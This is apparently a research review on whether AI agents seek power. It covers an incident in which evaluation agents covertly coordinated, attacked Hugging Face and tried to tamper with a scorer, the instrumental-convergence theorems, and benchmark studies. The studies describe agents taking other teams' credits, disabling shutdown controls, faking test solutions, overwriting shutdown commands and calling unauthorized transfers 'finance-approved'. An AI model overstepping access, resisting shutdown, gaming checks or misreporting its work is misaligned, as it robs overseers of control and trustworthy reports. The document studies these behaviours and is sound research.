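An agent needs far fewer attempts if it can learn from other agents. In July 2026, OpenAI started testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

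Several of the conditions were present here. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately because of unintended flaws in the test. The number of agents also made it more likely that one would find something unusual. Once one did, the discovery spread quickly. More than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of the first message. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within hours, hundreds of agents were using one agent's way into Hugging Face.

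The agents also shared the burden of exploration. A lone agent that tries something risky may fail its own task and gain nothing from what it learns. Some of these agents took such risks anyway to get information for the others. In Weitzman's terms, only one agent had to open a box for hundreds to learn what was inside. The group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone.

Even so, the agents undervalued an option they already had. They found a way to produce passing answers within hours, but spent most of their later work trying to get around a check on how they had obtained those answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the answers would have passed without this extra work. The agents did not correct the mistake in their discussions.

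This is good evidence that agents can pass strategies to one another quickly, but poor evidence of how often they will. At most about 6% of the agents launched took part in the communication, and the investigators studied only those that did. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. Nobody assigned impossible tasks at random, as researchers do when they block the permitted route in controlled tests. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable for much of the reading. But they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and in these the agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so ignorance of the limits does not explain why they joined.

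### Do people mostly copy their strategies?

On one view, people get nearly all of their long-term strategies from their culture. A young worker pays into a pension because her parents did and her employer handed her a form, and she may never have pictured being 80. Cultures tend to keep behavior that has served people well, so she acts as if she had planned carefully. If this is right, people miss useful strategies mainly because nobody around them uses those strategies, and being clever does not help much.

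In several of the cases, people took up a strategy after seeing an example of it. Football coaches did little with Romer's calculation but changed after a team won with the strategy. Even with their expertise, the economists in Sialkot got the idea for their die from a video of a Chinese factory. But examples do not always spread. The Indian textile firms picked up little from their better-run neighbors in nine years.

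The strong version of the view, that even planning is a set of behaviors people pick up from others, rests mostly on introspection. Carlsmith observes that people often do a decent job of an unfamiliar task on the first attempt, which counts against this view, although they may be recombining things they have seen. The hide-and-seek agents are a clearer exception because they had nobody to copy except one another, though they needed hundreds of millions of games.

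### Would AI systems discover power-seeking?

An AI system is unlikely to learn to seek power through trial and error. Most training tasks involve fixing a program or answering a question, and gathering influence would usually slow the system down without improving its score. Any benefit might come long after the task has ended, when no reward can reinforce the behavior. The system is also unlikely to find a plan with many steps by chance, as the sampling calculation showed. And when developers notice an attempt to gain unauthorized access or avoid shutdown, they generally penalize it.

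Developers can penalize only the attempts they notice. If some attempts succeed unnoticed and raise the score, training will reinforce them and perhaps the concealment too.

A language model, however, can learn about power-seeking from its training text rather than by trial and error. That text includes histories of coups, advice on office politics, novels about machines that refuse to be switched off, and quite possibly Omohundro's example of the chess robot. The model can draw on it to think of the strategy and understand why it works, which is much of what the seekers needed 75 million episodes to learn about ramps.

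A model that has read about power-seeking in its training text won't necessarily try it. The same text is full of objections to seizing power and stories in which it ends badly. Romer's paper clearly described a better method to coaches, but they didn't use it for more than a decade. Gemma 2 could calculate which button to press but usually pressed another. However, Qu's experiment showed that a strategy a model tries only occasionally can become common if it earns rewards. What a model reads could lead it to try power-seeking occasionally, and training could then make this more or less common by rewarding or punishing those attempts.

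These conditions favor some forms of power-seeking over others. The agents in July wanted access to other people's systems because it might help them pass a test within days. An agent that takes extra access to finish a blocked task can see almost immediately whether it helped, and other agents can copy it. An agent that behaves well for months to gain influence later gets no such feedback, so it would have to rely much more on planning or what it has read.

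## From "power would help" to "the agent will seek power"

Training rarely rewards an AI system for gaining power, but the best-known prediction that such systems will seek it does not depend on reward. The argument is that power is useful, so a capable agent will seek it. Bostrom stated this inference in a single sentence as the instrumental convergence thesis, and much of the later debate is about its assumptions.

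### Three claims in one thesis

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Goal Realization: some things, such as resources and survival, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

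Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and treats it as implying Goal Pursuit. Several later writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows. Warnings of catastrophe depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a much stronger claim than either. Most people pursue money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because they expect to fail and partly because most of them find the prospect unappealing.

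In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds the same ambiguity in talk of incentives. "The AI would have an incentive to gain resources" can mean that resources would be useful if it had them, or that trying to get them would be rational. The first reading is easier to defend but less useful for predicting what the AI will do. Gallow could use a billion dollars but is not likely to try to become a billionaire, because the money wouldn't be worth the time even if success were certain. Likewise, a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has a reason not to stockpile resources first, since that would delay the milk.

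The step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit can fail because of drawbacks like these or because of restraint, as when Thorstad leaves the bank alone. Power is not an unexploited strategy in either case.

An agent may also fail to seek power that would be worth pursuing on balance. It may never think of seeking power, may not have learned its value, may rely on a habit or learned heuristic, or may decide to seek power and then not act. Satisficing, or settling for a good enough option, can explain both these cases and those where power isn't worth pursuing, depending on whether a longer search would have been worthwhile.

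All of these explanations are compatible with Goal Realization, but some are likely to hold for longer than others as agents get better at planning. A better planner will overcome many of the lapses, but it may still conclude, as a weaker planner would, that gaining power would take too many resources or damage something it values.

### One outcome on the left, three on the right

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019; final version 2021) is the most influential attempt to prove something like Goal Pursuit. A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent comes to a fork in a path. Left leads to one outcome, and right leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three others. We don't know what the agent wants, so we treat the value it places on each outcome as an independent random number between 0 and 1.

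An agent that always picks the outcome it values most turns right three-quarters of the time, because each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite and three of them are on the right. The junction also gives the agent more power, as Turner and colleagues define it, because the best of three random values averages 0.75, while a single random value averages 0.5.

The argument holds even if the values aren't evenly spread. Suppose the left outcome is worth 0.9 to the agent and the others are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, so it goes left. Swapping the 0.9 with any of the other values makes going right best. There are three such swaps, so for every arrangement of these values that favors left, three favor right. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result for environments where the options down one path include a relabeled copy of the options down another.

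*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* applies this to shutdown. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, while a running agent can reach many, so staying on is optimal under most ways of assigning value to states. But an action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. An appendix to the paper gives a counterexample in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is less likely to be optimal.

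Thorstad objects that the proof counts ways of rearranging an agent's values, while a real agent acts on the values it has. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that does not show that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions creates many more arrangements in which he commits a crime, without making him any more dangerous. Similarly, how likely an AI system is to resist shutdown depends on how training gives it values, which the proof does not model.

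His other main objection concerns how to count outcomes. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most assignments of values favor entering it. The same thing happens at the fork if we split the left outcome into ten versions that differ only in the color of a lamp. With ten outcomes on the left and three on the right, the agent goes right only 3 times in 13.

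Thorstad sees two possible responses. If agents would go to Dreamland, developers have an easy fix. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, which also undermines the argument about shutdown. The second response is more plausible, and it weakens the theorem as a forecast. But a planner still has an ordinary reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot finish its task while it is off.

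Even a successful proof about shutdown would not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Power in this technical sense is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales would benefit from such a position too. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad points out that they offer little argument for this claim.

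### Changing how the agent chooses

Turner and colleagues' result describes agents that always choose the best option, but people, firms and trained networks often don't. Suppose an agent at the fork always checks the left outcome first and takes it if its value is above 0.5. Otherwise it checks the outcomes on the right one by one and takes the first that is above 0.5. If none is, it takes the best of the four.

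This agent goes left about 52% of the time, compared with 25% for the optimizer. Half the time the left outcome is good enough, so the agent never looks right. The other 2% or so comes from cases where all four values are low and the left one happens to be the highest. For an agent with threshold t,

chance of going left = (1 − t) + t⁴/4

| Threshold | Goes left |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 52% |
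| 0.7 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 26% |
| Optimizer | 25% |

An undemanding agent therefore mostly passes up the position with more options, while a very demanding one behaves almost like the optimizer.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the earlier result to agents that are not optimal. It requires the agent's choices to be "retargetable", meaning that whenever the agent chooses the smaller set of outcomes, rearranging the values can switch its choice to the larger set. If n different rearrangements always make this switch, and no two of them ever produce the same arrangement, then at least n times as many arrangements lead to the larger set as to the smaller one.

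The agent with the fixed search order fails this requirement. Suppose it values the left outcome at 0.6 and the others at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. All four values are above 0.5, so the agent accepts whichever one is on the left and goes left in all 24 arrangements. The optimizer goes right in 18 of them. Turner and Tadepalli give a more extreme example, a "stubborn" agent that makes the same choice whatever the values are, as a pure habit would.

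Turner and Tadepalli prove that an agent that settles for a good enough outcome still meets their requirement if it picks at random among all the outcomes above its threshold. At the fork, such an agent goes right three times in four whenever at least one outcome is good enough, just as often as the optimizer. The agent with the fixed order behaves differently because its choice depends on where an outcome is as well as how good it is.

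More generally, they show that the tendency appears in any decision rule that depends only on the expected values of the options, as long as the larger set contains copies of the smaller one. An agent that always picks the outcome it likes least also goes right three times in four, because the worst of the four outcomes is usually on the right too. An agent that picks an outcome at random does the same. The result is broad, but it reflects the number of outcomes on each side more than any skill at pursuing a goal.

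Several causes of unused strategies work like a fixed search order. A familiar solution that comes to mind first, or a learned preference for safe chess moves, puts one kind of option first for reasons other than its value in that case. The theorem may not apply to agents with such a bias, but this does not make them safe. If the agent with a threshold of 0.5 checks the three outcomes on the right first, it goes right 92% of the time, more often than the optimizer. A system that had learned to collect extra access before starting any task could seek power more often than its goals justify.

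An agent that explores poorly can also fail the requirement. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to leave the first room to make much progress. DQN, an early learning algorithm, explores too poorly to find the way out, so changing the rewards in other rooms cannot affect what it learns. A better explorer might stay in the first room for a key when the key is worth more than a sword elsewhere. If the two rewards were swapped, it would leave to get the sword.

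They argue from this that better training methods will be more retargetable, because developers want methods that can train an agent for many different tasks. They speculate that sufficiently advanced methods will train agents that seek power in the real world for most settings of the reward. They think today's agents are safe to train mainly because those agents cannot yet learn such complicated behavior.

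The result also depends on what can be retargeted. Suppose a player in the game will die unless it chooses one particular action out of five. If a learning method can redirect the player only among immediate actions, the player will, for most rewards, choose one of the other four. Only a method that can redirect the player among later outcomes tends to keep it alive. The same mathematics can therefore imply survival or death, depending on how far ahead the agent's goals guide its choices.

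### Does the result apply to trained agents?

Developers don't give AI systems random goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) tries to account for this by considering only goals that fit an agent's behavior in training. In CoinRun, for example, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level both fit, because the coin was always at the end in training. The paper assumes that the agent learns one of the compatible goals at random and then enters a situation unlike any in training, where it can shut down or carry on.

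Rewards in the new situation had no influence on training, so swapping them around still leaves a goal that fits. Suppose shutdown is the best choice under some goal. The agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to certain other states again and again. Shutdown must therefore be worth more than any of those states. If we swap its reward with that of one of them, carrying on becomes the better choice. With n such states, each goal that favors shutdown has at least n counterparts that favor avoiding it, so the share of compatible goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is at least

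n / (n + 1)

With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. The agent must learn a goal, and it must care about later rewards nearly as much as immediate ones. Rewards cannot be negative, and nothing the agent saw in training can be reachable from the new situation. The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally for the goal it has learned, so it does not cover agents that sometimes lapse.

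Turner himself objects to using such results to predict what language models will do. He doubts that training resembles a random draw from all the goals that fit the training data. His evidence comes from a network that learned to steer a mouse to cheese through mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. The vast majority of reward functions that fit the maze training would not reliably send the mouse toward either the corner or the cheese in a new maze. But the trained mouse tended to go to the top right and look for cheese there, much as Turner had predicted from what the training reinforced. He has since said he regrets the time he spent on the power-seeking theorems.

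Krakovna replied that the paper was never meant to cover language models. She also pointed out that it predicts only that an agent in a new situation will tend to avoid shutdown, not everything the agent will do. A mouse that seeks cheese or corners might still benefit from staying switched on. That is a reasonable point, but it assumes that survival is useful to the mouse and that the mouse can work that out. It gives no reason to expect the 90% figure to hold for real systems.

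### When power cannot be ranked

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of Bostrom's thesis without relying on the details of reinforcement learning. It considers agents that maximize expected value and whose goals we know almost nothing about. If such an agent could do everything from one position that it could from another, and more, it is more likely than not to choose the first. If a position expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk to reach it.

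Survival roughly fits this description, because a living agent can usually get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing. Free information fits too, since an agent can ignore what it learns. So the idea of instrumental convergence rests on a real tendency, at least for rational agents.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent must choose between two kinds of influence. A veto rules out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, giving it a 25% chance. The better choice depends on how many of the outcomes would satisfy the agent.

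| Agent | Chance of an outcome it likes with the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Likes nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| Likes one of the ten outcomes | 11% | 25% |

We can't say which position the agent will prefer without knowing more about its goals. Tarsney uses an example like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can reliably predict the choices of agents with unknown goals.

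This problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Absolute power would guarantee both agents in the table an outcome they like. The veto guarantees this only for the easily pleased agent, and the boost guarantees it for neither. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so it would tempt most agents of this kind unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it had very serious downsides. If future AI systems instead exist alongside many others of similar strength, seeking power will usually be risky and will close off other options, such as a quiet life, so convergence would be little help in predicting what they will do.

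Tarsney's agents never overlook an option or fail to act on their conclusions. His argument therefore establishes what would be rational for an agent close to absolute power, but a real system could still miss the opportunity. He also allows that an agent might dislike power for its own sake. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for power, so agents may still tend to seek power overall. Developers who have trained a system to accept human oversight do know something about its goals, although they may not know how well the training worked.

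Gallow also starts from random desires but lets the agent care about how it reaches an outcome. A system that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to take time off to gather resources. On this assumption, random desires are equally likely to favor each course of action. Going right at the fork still has a three in four chance of being best, but only because three of the four courses of action begin that way, each with a one in four chance.

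He finds three biases. An agent with random desires tends toward choices that leave less to chance and toward choices that leave it more options later. In many decisions, it also tends to preserve its current desires. He finds no general bias toward survival, resources or self-improvement.

A bias toward having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same decision again. Far more plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so an agent that has random desires and commits to a plan at the start will probably play.

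Few real decisions look like this game, but it shows why the prediction depends on which decisions an AI system will face. Gallow adds that an outcome can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either. He concludes that finding out how dangerous advanced AI would be requires empirical work on what such systems are likely to want.

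### Does an incentive become the main motive?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, describes it as a warning about the "almost unimaginable power" people are about to receive. Amodei considers power-seeking by AI systems a real risk but rejects the prediction that it is inevitable. He thinks people who make that prediction mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. They assume that an AI model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically much more complex.

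Defenders of this view give the example of a programming agent that can see how taking over the world might, in theory, make its software more likely to get written. The agent could understand this argument and still just write the code, because training shaped it to write code, not to maximize the probability that the software exists. Similarly, a person may find no flaw in an argument for seizing power and still not want to act on it. If the agent cares about writing good code, and not about getting the software to exist by any means, then it is not leaving a useful strategy unused.

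Critics of the essay answer that convergence describes how agents behave in markets, biology and computer security, and that current AI systems show little of it because they are not yet very powerful. They argue that a system without any such tendency could not do the hardest things its developers want. They also argue that if one developer built a powerful system that did not seek power, another could build a stronger one that did.

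One critic also dismisses ordinary human failures as evidence, because people fall short for all kinds of reasons. The critic would rather learn about effective agents from settings where competition is fierce and outstanding success is possible. The evidence from those settings is mixed. Competition pushed the hide-and-seek agents to use ramps and boxes that they had ignored for millions of games. But professional football coaches, who also compete fiercely, for millions of dollars a year, passed up a free improvement for more than a decade.

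The best reply to the skeptics is about how AI systems are trained, and it does not depend on how people behave. Developers want systems that can finish longer and harder tasks, so they train them to notice more options, learn from what they try, drop shortcuts that fail and act on their conclusions. To them, nearly every lapse is a defect to train away. In the fork example, this is like raising the agent's threshold from 0.2 to 0.9, which cuts its chance of going left from 80% to 26%. *Instrumental convergence*, an online article about the idea, similarly argues that two very strong chess engines are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones, which have individual quirks. If this reply is right, the lapses of today's systems are a poor guide to how later systems will behave.

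Capability may also reduce the downsides of seeking power. Gallow warns against assuming this, because what counts as a downside depends on what an agent wants to avoid, and we can't know that for an unfamiliar mind. He is right that intelligence alone does not make an agent indifferent to breaking rules or harming people. But for almost any goal, some downsides do shrink with ability, including the risk that a plan fails and the time it takes. Gallow might well try to become a billionaire, for example, if he could do it in an afternoon.

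The skeptics' best answer is that training removes only the lapses that lower reward. Suppose training at the fork counts any outcome above 0.5 as a success and everything else as a failure. The agent that checks the left first then succeeds as often as the optimizer, so changing its search order would not raise its score. Many real tasks are like this. A coding agent earns full marks when its program passes the tests, so it loses no reward by never trying to gain control of servers it doesn't need. The Go programs became superhuman without learning to judge loops of stones correctly, because their usual opponents did not exploit the mistake.

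This answer is weaker for a system that has learned to plan in general. If Carlsmith is right that flexible systems need a general way of reasoning about means and ends, a model could learn to look for unusual routes to a goal while fixing software and later apply the same skill to gaining influence, even if it was never rewarded for seeking power. Extra resources also have more time to become useful on longer tasks, so ignoring them may start to lower the score. The answer therefore works best for short tasks and for shortcuts tied to particular situations.

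More capable agents will not necessarily be less restrained, because getting better at choosing means does not by itself change what an agent values. A more capable agent may also recognize more of the harm a plan would cause. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumors if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He cites this kind of understanding as a reason to doubt that advanced systems will be dramatically misaligned. But the exchange only shows what the model could say, and a model can fail to act on a correct moral judgment, just as it can on a correct calculation.

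Even restraint that never weakens may not prevent power-seeking, because a more capable agent will have more opportunities to gain power. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in to each opportunity, independent of the others. The chance that it gives in at least once is about 1% over ten opportunities and 63% over a thousand.

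## What tests of language models have found

Researchers have begun to test how often language models use a strategy without being told to. These tests measure a model's propensity to use a strategy, rather than its capability to carry it out. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can have one without the other. A model might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing which commands would work, or it might know the commands but use them only when told to.

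Researchers can test a capability by asking the model for the behavior. They can't test propensity this way, because a model that seeks power on request is only following instructions. Instead, they have to build a situation where the behavior is possible and useful, leave the choice to the model, and repeat the test often enough to get a rate. That rate depends on the situation as much as on the model.

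### Seven tasks with a tempting shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built seven office tasks for *Instrumental Choices*, in which an agent types commands on a simulated work computer. Each task has an official route and a shortcut. The prompt describes the task but not the shortcut, which the agent can discover from the available files and tools.

| Task | Official route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
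| Get a ledger audit to pass | Reconcile the accounts and run the official check | Transfer tokens into a restricted reserve |
| Keep a cloud service running on a short budget | Scale services and request an extension | Take another team's credits without approval |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and request priority | Submit it from a more privileged account |
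| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Check each stage and pause if blocked | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save a training run before a cost limit ends it | Save a copy and request an extension | Disable the cost or shutdown controls |
| Submit analyses before a machine shuts down | Request an extension and use the official tool | Tamper with the shutdown controls |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Use the approved handoff queue | Leave hidden notes for future sessions |

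Disabling shutdown controls and taking another team's credits are standard examples of power-seeking. Some of the other actions are closer to ordinary rule-breaking, and the researchers included them for comparison.

Ten models attempted every task three times in each of eight versions, for 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the computer, so the main results don't depend on the models' explanations. The models used the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

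The rate varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash used the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they accounted for two-thirds of all cases. The other eight models averaged 2.2%, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never used it. The cloud budget, software rollout and machine shutdown tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases.

Comparing the eight versions shows what changes the rate. Each row below covers 210 runs. The researchers report several results as differences between versions, so the counts for those results are calculated from the differences.

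| Version | Runs in which agents used the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the rules forbid the shortcut and the official route works | 4 |
| Baseline, but someone is watching | 6 |
| Baseline, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential framing added | 3 |
| The rules allow the shortcut | 17 |
| The rules allow the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 |
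| The rules forbid the shortcut, but the official route is blocked | 37 |

### Which causes the comparisons separate

In the two versions that allowed the shortcut, agents used it 17 times when it helped and once when it did not. If they had merely been trying every tool they found, making the shortcut useless should have made little difference. This is the clearest evidence that usefulness matters, and it gives a little support to the idea that agents pursue means because those means are useful.

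Lifting the ban also raised the number of runs in which agents took the shortcut from 4 to 17, so the rule seems to have restrained some agents. But obedience can't explain the other 193 runs, in which agents passed up the shortcut even though it was useful and allowed. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, even without the ban.

These agents were probably not passing up a useful strategy. In the versions where the official route worked, they completed 98.9% of the tasks, nearly always by that route. The shortcut could have saved them some effort, but it could hardly have improved the result. The agents may have stopped at the first workable method, compared the two routes and seen no gain, or never noticed the shortcut. The results don't show which.

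Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising the count from 4 to 37. Some models therefore used a shortcut only when they had no other way to finish, much as some commuters found better routes only when a strike closed their station. A review of the transcripts confirmed 83 cases as shortcuts aimed at the task. In 74 of them, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy, or another document that stated the limits, before acting. Ignorance of the rules is therefore unlikely to explain most cases, though opening a document doesn't prove that the agent understood it.

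In the cloud budget task, the agents were still 500 credits short after making the permitted savings. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 seems to have shown restraint, because it left the task unfinished and told the user about the shortfall.

It is less clear why agents held back in the other runs with a blocked route. They did not use the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. Some may have been obeying the rules, while others may have failed to find the shortcut or lacked the skill to use it. Agents used the shortcut in 18% of these runs but completed the task in only 12%, so some tried it and still failed. A ninth version, with the official route blocked and the shortcut allowed, would have helped separate these explanations. Agents that had been obeying the rule should then use the shortcut, while those that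 couldn't find it or make it work still would not.

A small follow-up suggests that even the models that showed the least restraint were capable of it. The researchers reran the blocked version of the three most affected tasks with the two Gemini models, which used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the agents of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, and giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. The last change is particularly useful to know about because it gave the agents an alternative instead of only telling them what not to do.

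Some agents also misdescribed what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, called an unauthorized transfer "finance-approved". Such statements could be deception or careless reporting, and the transcripts alone aren't enough to tell which. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent long-term planning against the user. A model's use of a shortcut to finish its current task is also weak evidence about whether it would gather influence to use later.

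### Power-seeking when the task doesn't need it

When an agent's route to its goal is blocked, gaining power helps it complete the task. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) instead tested whether agents take power they don't need. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them routine maintenance jobs that they could complete with the access they had. For example, an agent asked to create a read-only account for an auditor would count as seeking power if it also gave itself permanent administrator rights.

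Each model worked through a sequence of ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. An AI judge flagged 51 of them, or 1.82%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags, which lowers the rate to about 1.4%. They also checked a sample of the 2,749 tasks the judge had cleared and found no missed cases.

A low rate is only informative if the judge can detect power-seeking when it happens. As a positive control, the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to persist when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs. This shows that it can detect blatant power-seeking, but one unnecessary permission in a long list of commands is much harder to spot.

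In two of the conditions, the agent was warned in the prompt that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The judge flagged 7 cases (1% of tasks) with the threat alone and 14 (2%) without it. As with the critical stakes in *Instrumental Choices*, the threat did not make power-seeking more common.

When Claude Opus 4.6's score fell below the threshold, the model often went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier, and openly stated the goal of getting above 70%. The judge counted this as self-preservation. Someone who works late to avoid being fired is also preserving themselves, so whether the behavior is worrying depends on how the model goes about it. Here it took no extra privileges and hid nothing.

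Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, at 5.6%, but some of its cases look like confusion. It could see the names of upcoming tasks and sometimes started on the next one, guessing what the instructions would be. An agent that misunderstands its assignment can be mistaken for one that is expanding its role.

Grok 4 Fast had the lowest rate, zero, and Azarm and colleagues suggest this was because it gave up early. When a task was difficult, it typically tried for four or five turns and moved on. It never opened the files containing the tests, so it could not write a fake solution to pass them, as GPT-5 Mini did. It also completed at most 43% of its tasks, while GPT-5.2 reached 75%. If Grok 4 Fast didn't cheat because it gave up early, training it to persist could make it both more useful and less safe.

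Persistence may matter for power-seeking more generally. The judge flagged 8.7% of the tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, but 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. The relationship remained among runs of the same task. However, longer runs also offer more opportunities to do something unnecessary, and the pattern did not appear within every model.

### How the rate changes during training

Both benchmarks test finished models, whereas Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed one model through its training. They gave the same 76 written scenarios to 16 copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different stages of training and released by its developers. An AI judge scored each response for signs of behavior such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted actions.

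| Stage of training | Responses the judge flagged |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38% |
| Step 175 | 34% |
| Step 200 | 46% |
| Step 800 | 22% |
| Step 1,375 | 17% |
| Final model | 12% |

Most of the early rise happened before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is only six scenarios above the level at which reinforcement learning started, and the rate had dipped just before it, so the peak could be noise. The evidence for the later fall is stronger. The final model's rate is lower than that of the copy trained only on example answers by a statistically significant margin, and a larger model from the same family also ended lower, at 22% compared with 36%.

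The training used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gaining resources or avoiding shutdown would not have raised the score, so it makes sense that training did not encourage them. It is less obvious why the rate fell. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training may have made the model favor the kinds of response that earned rewards, so it produced others less often though it still could. If so, training changed the model's propensity with little effect on its capability.

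The absolute percentages deserve little weight. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 69% of the labels on average and on only 55% at the peak, which is barely more than chance. They agreed on 88% for the final model, but the first judge flagged only 12% of those responses, so a second judge that flagged nothing would have agreed just as often.

The scenarios also test what models write rather than what they do, and some prompts encourage the behavior being tested. In one, the model is organizing a climate conference that skeptics plan to attend, and the prompt includes a request for any steps that people might not immediately notice. Finally, the researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Models trained to reason often write at length before they answer, so if later copies did this more, some of the fall could come from responses that were cut off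 before the relevant part.

### How much the prompt can change

Rates as different as 1% and 46% mostly reflect different tests. *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (Hopman and colleagues, 2026) studied self-preservation, resource acquisition and agents' attempts to protect their goals. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the rates were low in realistic situations but highly sensitive to short prompt passages that encouraged the agent to act independently. This is why *Instrumental Choices* keeps its prompts plain and puts the temptation in the surrounding files.

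*SchemeArena* (2026) describes a way to study such effects more systematically by varying the features of a scenario separately. It examines when agents scheme (covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals) of their own accord, and separately, what helps them succeed when they receive guidance. However, another language model makes up the results of the agents' commands, so the agents are acting in a simulated environment.

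A prompt can also make a harmless mistake look like self-preservation. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish had models solve math problems and told them partway through to let themselves be shut down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command. In a reply, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda argued that unclear instructions explain much of this behavior. The models were told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, and it was unclear which instruction took priority.

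Summerfield and colleagues argue that many alarming experiments give a model conflicting instructions, and that the results only sound menacing because one of those instructions concerns shutdown. They compare this to telling a model to recommend dessert A while also informing it that dessert B is better. If the model wavered between the two, nobody would conclude that it was dangerous.

Those who consider the resistance instrumental can reply that some models overwrote the shutdown command even when the prompt explicitly told them not to. Resistance can also be instrumental if a model doesn't value survival for its own sake. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, resists being switched off only because it can't play chess without power. The dispute is over whether a model overrides the shutdown because it thinks its user wants the problems finished, or despite knowing that its user wants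 it to shut down. Stating clearly that shutdown takes priority should stop a model that misunderstood its user, but might not stop one that knowingly disobeys. Another test would be to interrupt the work without a shutdown, for example by asking the model to hand the remaining problems to a colleague. A model that ignored this request as often as it overrode shutdown would be trying to finish the task rather than keep itself running.

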